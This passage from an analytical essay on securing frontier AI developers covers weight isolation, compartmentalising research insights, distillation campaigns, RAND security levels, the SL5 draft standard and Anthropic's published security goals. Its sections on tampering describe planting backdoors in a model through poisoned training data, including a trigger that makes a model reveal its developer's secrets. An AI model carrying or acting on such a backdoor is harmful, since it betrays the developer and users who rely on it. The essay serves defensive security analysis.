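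Separation also makes cleaning up easier. CISA expected federal agencies to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days to evict the SVR. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told agencies that couldn't confirm all their credential activity was harmless to assume that the intruders held the highest administrative credentials on the SolarWinds server. If a developer suffered a similar breach but had kept its weights separate from its office network, it could rebuild that network without having to assume that the weights had been stolen.

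These measures resolve most of the control-plane objection if the separation is real. The weak points are the people and software that cross the boundary. An intruder who spends a year in the office network can learn which administrators to bribe and which suppliers to attack, so detecting the intruder sooner still reduces the risk.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

An intruder who never reaches the weights can still steal the techniques behind them, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. In principle, a rival who stole a year's worth of such progress could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power it would otherwise need.

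Egress limits are nearly useless for protecting training code and research insights, because both take up so little data. A complete training pipeline might take 50,000 lines of code, or about 2 MB. At the 0.23 Mbit/s limit, copying out a 1 TB model takes 400 days, but copying out the pipeline takes a little over a minute. Other insights are even smaller and can be written in a few sentences.

Insights are also hard to centralise, and people can pass them on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add six ways of stealing insights to RAND's list of 38 ways of stealing weights. The six include reading over somebody's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and getting information from former employees. The 20 experts they consulted thought even amateurs could use several routes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. The experts worried most about people,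 especially employees who reveal information in casual talk or at conferences.

The main defence is to divide the secrets into compartments, so that no one person or laptop holds them all. RAND's insight levels, which run parallel to SL1 to SL5, make this stricter step by step:

- Level 2 is an informal rule that only teams who need sensitive research get to see it.
- Level 3 adds formal compartments with code names and lists of authorised people. The identity system enforces the lists.
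- Level 4 encrypts the compartments separately, so that even a privileged user in one cannot read another.
- Level 5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the top compartments. It also restricts travel, bans remote work on insights and may house staff on site.

At level 3, an intruder who takes over the identity system can open every compartment at once. The separate encryption at level 4 remedies this if different people manage the keys.

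Compartments also lose much of their value if the intruder stays long enough to spread. As an illustration, suppose a developer has ten secret techniques and each researcher works on two of them, chosen at random. An intruder who hijacks one researcher's laptop gets 20% of the techniques instead of all of them, but one who spreads to six laptops can expect to get about 74%. A defender who relies on compartments therefore also needs to stop lateral movement.

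Compartments also hinder research, which often advances by combining ideas from different teams. An internal AI assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another. The experts disagreed about whether the higher levels were worth the cost, and those with a cybersecurity background were more doubtful about shielded rooms and soundproofing than those from the intelligence community.

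A developer can choose different security levels for its model weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for the weights and only level 2 for the insights, if the developer thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. For the insights, the cheap measures at the bottom of the scale are mostly early defences, such as software that watches key laptops for intruders. A developer that wants to protect its insights therefore still needs laptop security, even if its weights are strongly protected.

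### Tampering with training or code

Some intruders may want to damage a model. *Threat Model*, part of the proposed standard for SL5, notes that states have strong incentives both to acquire advanced AI and to stop rivals from acquiring it. It lists the inputs to a model among the assets to protect, because an intruder could use them to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

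A saboteur needs to get data in, and a training run takes in enormous amounts of it, so a strict limit on outgoing traffic doesn't help. GAO points out that the SolarWinds intruders mainly wanted to spy, but that their access would have allowed "far more destructive operations". They had already changed a product without its maker noticing.

Verified builds work well against tampering with code, but data is harder to protect. The developer can record a fingerprint of each data set when approving it, and the training system can refuse any data that doesn't match. This catches later changes but not data that was already poisoned when it arrived.

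Checking a finished model for tampering is harder than checking a program. A developer can rebuild a program in three places and compare the results, but repeating a training run that cost $78 million is impractical, and small rounding differences would keep the copies from matching exactly. The developer could instead rerun a random sample of training steps on separately administered machines and look for large differences. This might reveal altered training code, but it would miss poisoned data because the rerun would use the same data.

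Tampering can also help a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poisoning a model's training data so that the model reveals the developer's insights when triggered, and security staff at leading AI companies see this as a growing concern.

### Using the model where it is

An intruder may benefit from a model without stealing it. If a developer's best model is worth most for automated research, as the proposed SL5 standard predicts, someone who controls a researcher's account could give the model their own tasks, run them on the developer's chips, and read the answers.

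The model's answers take up far less space than its weights. Mandiant puts the median stay for spies at 122 days. An intruder who took a million tokens a day (about 750,000 words) for that long would take less than half a gigabyte. That is about one two-thousandth of the size of a 1 TB model, and less than 0.2% of the data that a 0.23 Mbit/s limit would let out in that time.

A narrow interface protects the weights well, but this intruder wants access to the interface itself. The developer has to limit what each account may ask for and record every request in a log that neither the account's owner nor the system's administrators can change. A quota would stop an intruder from running thousands of experiments at once. But if the hijacked account belongs to a researcher who normally runs thousands, the intruder can hide among the legitimate work. Requests that don't fit the researcher's project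 would be the main clue, as they were in the Lockheed Martin case, where the intruder collected unrelated data.

### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, requires no break-in, because the imitator can buy access like any other customer. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most leading companies forbid others to do it. The imitation may be weaker than the original, and the imitator still needs chips to train it.

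OpenAI said in 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). It repeated the charge in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described Chinese companies using third-party routers to get around its access restrictions.

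Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) has the most detailed figures. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Some of the abilities it sought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
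| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and request data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

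On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that the Chinese government was probably aware of this and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

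Large-scale distillation quite likely took place, since two companies and three agencies describe similar methods. It is less clear how much it contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure its role in China's wider AI sector. DeepSeek accounts for under 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted, though it may have taken more from other companies. Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Computer Weekly points out that the accusers face accusations of training on other people's data without permission. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's claims when Liu wrote.

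An egress limit doesn't help against distillation. If the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to about 64 GB, which a service producing a million tokens a second sends out in under five hours. Limits on each account don't help much, because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 each. Developers have to find the accounts that work together. Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts and coordinated traffic, shares what it finds with other companies, and checks the identity of educational, research and start-up customers more strictly. Blocking accounts is slow, since one reseller network ran more than 20,000 at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

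A developer can avoid the problem for its best model by not selling access to it. An imitator would then need a hijacked account or a bribed employee, and the early defences would matter again.

### What still depends on finding the intruder

How much a developer needs early detection depends partly on whether evicting an intruder undoes the harm.

| Harm | Best defence if nobody notices the intruder | Effect of evicting them later |
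| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of weights through the control plane | Separate administration, verified builds, a cap in hardware | None once the copy is out |
| Theft of insights | Compartments | Protects only future insights |
| Tampering with code | Verified builds | The developer can rebuild the software |
| Tampering with training data | Fingerprints of approved data, which miss data poisoned at the source | The developer can retrain, if it knows what changed |
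| Use of the model in place | Quotas | Ends the misuse |
| Distillation through customer accounts | Account checks | Doesn't apply |

Early disruption is most valuable for protecting insights. They leak through the laptops and people that early defences cover, compartmentalising them only slows the loss, and nobody can take back a stolen idea. However, monitoring laptops will not catch a researcher who reveals too much at a conference.

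Dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes undetected, tracks unauthorized use of the model on the developer's own systems more closely than it tracks any other harm. Each extra day gives the intruder about another day of the model's work, so halving the time to detection roughly halves the loss. Keeping the weights in a well-separated environment protects them reasonably well even while an intruder remains in the office network.

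## How developers and standards divide the effort

RAND's benchmarks, the proposed SL5 standard and Anthropic's published plans all combine measures to stop intrusions early with measures to protect the model weights after a breach. The balance depends on the attacker and on how long each measure takes to build.

### How RAND's list changes with the attacker

RAND's researchers asked experts to score 38 ways of advancing towards the weights from 1 to 5, based on how likely one operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They then assigned the defenses against each attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1, and adjusted the lists after further discussion. Eight of the attacks are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers, so a developer worried only about criminals can ignore them.

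The table counts the measures that RAND's summary adds at each level. "Weight security" covers the storage of the weights, access to them and the buildings they are in. "Network and other assets" covers accounts, laptops, software and suppliers. The rest include staff training, testing and incident response.

| Level | New measures | Weight security | Network and other assets | The rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
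| SL1 | 26 | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| SL2 | 40 | 8 | 17 | 15 |
| SL3 | 40 | 17 | 8 | 15 |
| SL4 | 41 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| SL5 | 17 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

SL2 is mostly security basics applied everywhere. RAND's main worry at this level is blind spots. It would start with the most common attacks, checking that the company correctly enforces its email security, password rules and multifactor authentication. Most of this work aims to stop intrusions early.

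The emphasis shifts to the weights at SL3, which adds about twice as many measures for them as for the network. SL3 has to stop dishonest employees, who are already past the early defences. The same measures also work against an outsider who has hijacked an employee's account.

At SL4 the critical controls move into hardware, and RAND would also give staff very simple laptops, with an interface about as limited as a Chromebook's. SL5 is mainly about isolating the weights, and more than half of its new measures concern them.

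These counts are a poor guide to cost. "Completely isolated network" in the SL5 list and a ban on staff sharing devices at SL1 each count as one entry. RAND's weight category also includes a few items that are not really last-step protection, such as compliance with general government security standards.

Because the levels are cumulative, a developer that reached SL5 would have 52 measures for the weights and 54 for the network and other assets, although some stronger measures replace weaker versions. RAND's shift towards the weights therefore changes what a developer adds next, without removing the early defences.

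### Finishing one level before the next

This fits RAND's advice to get one level working well before paying for the next. A small calculation supports RAND's warning that strength against one class of attack does not make up for weakness against another.

Suppose an intelligence service can either break in over the network or bribe an employee, and each route has a 20% chance of getting the weights. The developer has enough money to halve one of these risks. If it spends everything on the network, the service can bribe an employee and still have a 20% chance. If it splits the money evenly, and each dollar cuts either risk by the same proportion, both risks fall to about 14%. The even split is better whenever the attacker can see which route is weaker, and state services do a lot of reconnaissance.

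RAND's experts disagreed about which measures matter most, but they largely agreed about what belongs in SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they argued over details, with some wanting the level slightly higher and others slightly lower. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about basic concepts.

They likewise mostly agreed about attacks that use stolen passwords and software flaws, but agreed much less about physical break-ins, bribery and compromised suppliers. They disagreed especially about exploiting undisclosed software flaws at scale and about side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from traces such as a chip's electrical emissions.

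Besides confidential computing, the experts agreed overwhelmingly on the importance of modern, well-run security infrastructure, which lets a team see and control its own systems. This is the closest the study comes to a consensus for early defence, though good infrastructure also makes the last-step controls work better.

All of this is the judgement of about 30 people in 2024. RAND did not test whether a company at SL3 stops more thefts than one at SL2. The agreement about basics deserves more weight than the views on SL4 and SL5, because many more companies have been attacked while using the basics.

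### What the SL5 draft puts first

RAND makes an exception to its one-level-at-a-time advice for measures that take years to build. Thiergart and colleagues built their draft standard around that exception. Version 0.1 covers only requirements with long lead times: building facilities, buying hardware and developing an organisation's abilities. They argue that nobody can add these at short notice. For example, a data centre with the wrong walls has to be replaced, which takes far longer than changing a firewall rule. Their SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

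The draft has five parts, and they don't all concern the last steps of a theft.

| Part | What has to start early | Where it mainly acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | An isolated network, with separate enclaves for the weights | Last steps |
| Machines | AI chips that protect the weights even from the server they sit in | Last steps |
| Buildings | Shielded rooms to US intelligence standards | Physical entry, and leaks through walls and cables |
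| Staff | Five tiers of vetting and monitoring | Insiders, before and after they get access |
| Suppliers | Inspected hardware and screened data | First steps |

The building rules come from the standards for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. All equipment inside uses wired connections, and people enter through a small chamber whose two doors never open at the same time. Which of these rules apply depends on whether the developer wants to protect only the weights and keys, or also wants to protect its research ideas and prevent sabotage of its systems. This affects construction, so the developer has to decide early whether to guard against eavesdropping as well as copying.

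Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that two parts may not work. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a capable attacker has poisoned.

The draft leaves out most ordinary early defences because Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay, a set of additions to an existing NIST catalogue of controls. They say SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which they plan to map later, so a developer that built the enclaves and skipped the baseline would be misreading the standard.

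Other bodies are working on the levels in between. The agenda for a 2026 NIST workshop on AI data centre security lists talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An SL3 standard may matter sooner, since OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below that level, according to press reports.

### What Anthropic has promised

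Anthropic has published more detail about its plans than the other developers discussed here. The safeguards it introduced in May 2025 consist of more than 100 security controls covering an intrusion from first entry through lateral movement to extraction of the weights. They mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do about stronger attackers. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, if a model became capable enough to be dangerous. Since February 2026 the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

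Anthropic includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only in its recommendations for the industry. It recommends this level for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as today's. For automated research, it promises ambitious security experiments and much closer monitoring of its own systems. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because the world might be less safe if one developer stopped to build defences while its rivals carried on.

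Anthropic's policy would base the required security on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Under this approach, if two rival developers both accepted the regime, neither would have to treat the other as a threat to its weights, so a good treaty could replace some security measures.

Anthropic lists its dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. The table combines them with the earlier controls.

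| Measure | Where it mainly acts | Status, by Anthropic's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only approved programs run on staff computers | First steps | In place since 2025 |
| Two people must approve access to the weights | Last steps | In place since 2025 |
| Limits on outgoing data | Last steps | "Preliminary" version in place since 2025 |
| Central records of AI development, which AI searches for threats | Any step | Goal for 1 January 2027 |
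| A long list of general security improvements | Any step | Goal for 1 July 2027, for "a strong majority" of the list |
| Isolated environments for running models | Last steps | Prototype built, use planned "in the near future" |

### A choice Anthropic made in May

The most interesting entry for the early-versus-late argument is the last one, because Anthropic had to choose between it and the general improvements.

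In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of launching some "moonshot" security projects. One candidate was a small mock research environment with isolated networks and matching physical security, meant to show how much these conditions would slow its researchers. By April it had chosen this project and planned to finish a parts inventory and a first cost estimate by 15 May.

On 5 May it moved that date to 30 September so that the same people could speed up the general improvements, which it thought would bring greater safety benefits for now. It also said that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

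Anthropic, facing real costs, chose to fix many small weaknesses first, as RAND's advice would suggest. Its list of improvements is also meant to protect the weights and the training process, so this isn't quite a choice of early over late defence. Anthropic hasn't published the list.

By October the company was more optimistic. It had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity, and begun adding some of the controls to its production systems. The roadmap doesn't include a figure for the lost productivity, which other developers need.

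Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the roadmap's earlier versions, shows that the original goal included physical security controls to match the isolated networks. According to the October update, the team did not focus on those controls. Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, which is a fair description of the network part but generous for the goal as a whole.

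### Promises and practice

Every status in the table comes from Anthropic. The archive lets outsiders see when a date changes, but it doesn't let them check that a control works. Most companies don't show even date changes. Anthropic redacts the public roadmap partly to avoid informing attackers, and gives the full version only to its employees, its board and its oversight trust. The scaling policy requires outside review of the company's regular risk reports. This is a step towards verification, but reviewing a report is different from attacking the systems it describes, as RAND's testers would.

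The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than the cloud companies whose computers hold them. It interprets an earlier Anthropic commitment, which it admits is slightly ambiguous, as a promise to resist corporate espionage teams even at those companies, and concludes that Anthropic probably could not do so.

The argument is an inference, without evidence of a theft. But its premise is sound for any developer that rents its computers and leaves the weights readable to the host. Confidential computing is the main way to reduce dependence on the host. Developers can also build their own data centres. Anthropic is doing more of this, so it added goals for data centre security in October.

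The evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind is thinner and older. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo compared version 2 of the two companies' frameworks for handling dangerous models. He co-wrote the RAND study, so he was measuring the frameworks against a scale he helped create.

For models that gave a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event", DeepMind planned only SL2 security, which does not cover attacks by criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

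Nevo concluded that neither company planned to secure its systems robustly, but his evidence supports only the narrower claim that neither had promised to. The press report that put OpenAI near SL3 suggests that it did more than it had promised. Companies also revise these frameworks, so his comparison may not reflect what either promises now. Labeling such general commitments as early or late defenses would mean little, since a promise to reach SL2 is mostly a promise to take basic security measures.

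### What the stricter measures cost

Some last-step protection takes few resources. In an older post on securing frontier models, Anthropic recommended a system in which nobody has permanent access to critical machines. Staff instead ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. Anthropic thought even small AI companies could adopt this system.

Isolation is much more expensive, and researchers would be the first to notice its effects. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the weight enclaves. A researcher studying a model's internals might now try twenty small changes to a program in an afternoon, but inside an enclave each version would have to be tested and signed before it ran. Outside data, including code and images, would also have to wait in a separate area for screening.

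Isolation can have a large effect on a company's competitive position. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If isolation slows its research by 10%, it loses 1.2 months a year and keeps its lead for two and a half years. If the slowdown is 30%, it loses the lead in ten months. These percentages are invented, but they show why a developer would want to measure the slowdown before promising anything.

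At SL5, RAND would also put security so far above availability that engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. A model that serves paying customers would be offline for longer unless the developer had spare capacity.

The draft standard also requires two people with the highest clearance to be in a protected zone at all times, and they must escort every visitor, including repair technicians. Covering two posts round the clock takes 336 hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees per zone before allowing for holidays and illness. RAND's SL4 calls for specialists who can find undisclosed software flaws and have dealt with intelligence agencies, and few such people exist.

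Disrupting intrusions early has its own drawbacks in an AI data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns that monitoring methods that work in an ordinary company may be infeasible at the speed AI systems move data. It adds that shutting down machines to contain an intruder means losing their computing time.

Assuming each chip is worth $2 an hour, taking a 100,000-chip cluster offline costs $4.8 million a day. CISA expected agencies to disconnect their networks for three to five days to evict the SolarWinds intruders. Disconnecting the cluster for that long would cost between $14 million and $24 million, so a developer will want to be very sure that a shutdown is necessary before starting one.

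### Whether anyone will adopt isolation

Sceptics can make a strong case that developers will not isolate their weights until it is too late. Nevo argues that the market won't make them do it, because a developer bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model, and whoever pays for strict security first falls behind rivals who don't. Anthropic's refusal to commit alone to SL4-like security is what we would expect if Nevo is right.

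The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the task force, acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path SL5 will probably come after automated AI research.

RAND argues that better interfaces remove much of the conflict between security and research speed. Suppose strict isolation slows people who work directly on the weights by 30% and everyone else by 5%. If a fifth of the researchers need direct access, the average slowdown is 10%. If all of them do, it is 30%. Good interfaces reduce the number of people who need direct access, and the draft standard tries to do the same by letting AI models run their experiments outside the enclaves. The 10% average understates the slowdown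 if the whole company waits for that fifth to finish, so RAND's argument is strongest where most research needs only the model's answers.

Anthropic's October update is modest evidence for the reply. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible soon, but by October it was planning to run models in isolated environments. Isolation is easiest for running a finished model, which needs little more than questions going in and answers coming out. Nevo suggests a similar order for government pilot facilities, which would run models but not train them. The sceptics are still likely to be right about training and research on the model's internals.

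The Task Force and Nevo also suggest building the rooms and ordering the right chips now, and deciding later whether to switch the restrictions on. This preparation doesn't slow research until the restrictions are on, so competitive pressure against it is weaker, but Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would still cost tens of billions of dollars.

This plan's weakness is the six months between the decision and the protection. A developer has to recognise a dangerous model that far ahead, and Anthropic's own forecasts are not that precise. Until the protection is in place, the weights depend on the SL2 and SL3 measures the developer has finished, and the later protection can't recover anything an intruder has already copied.
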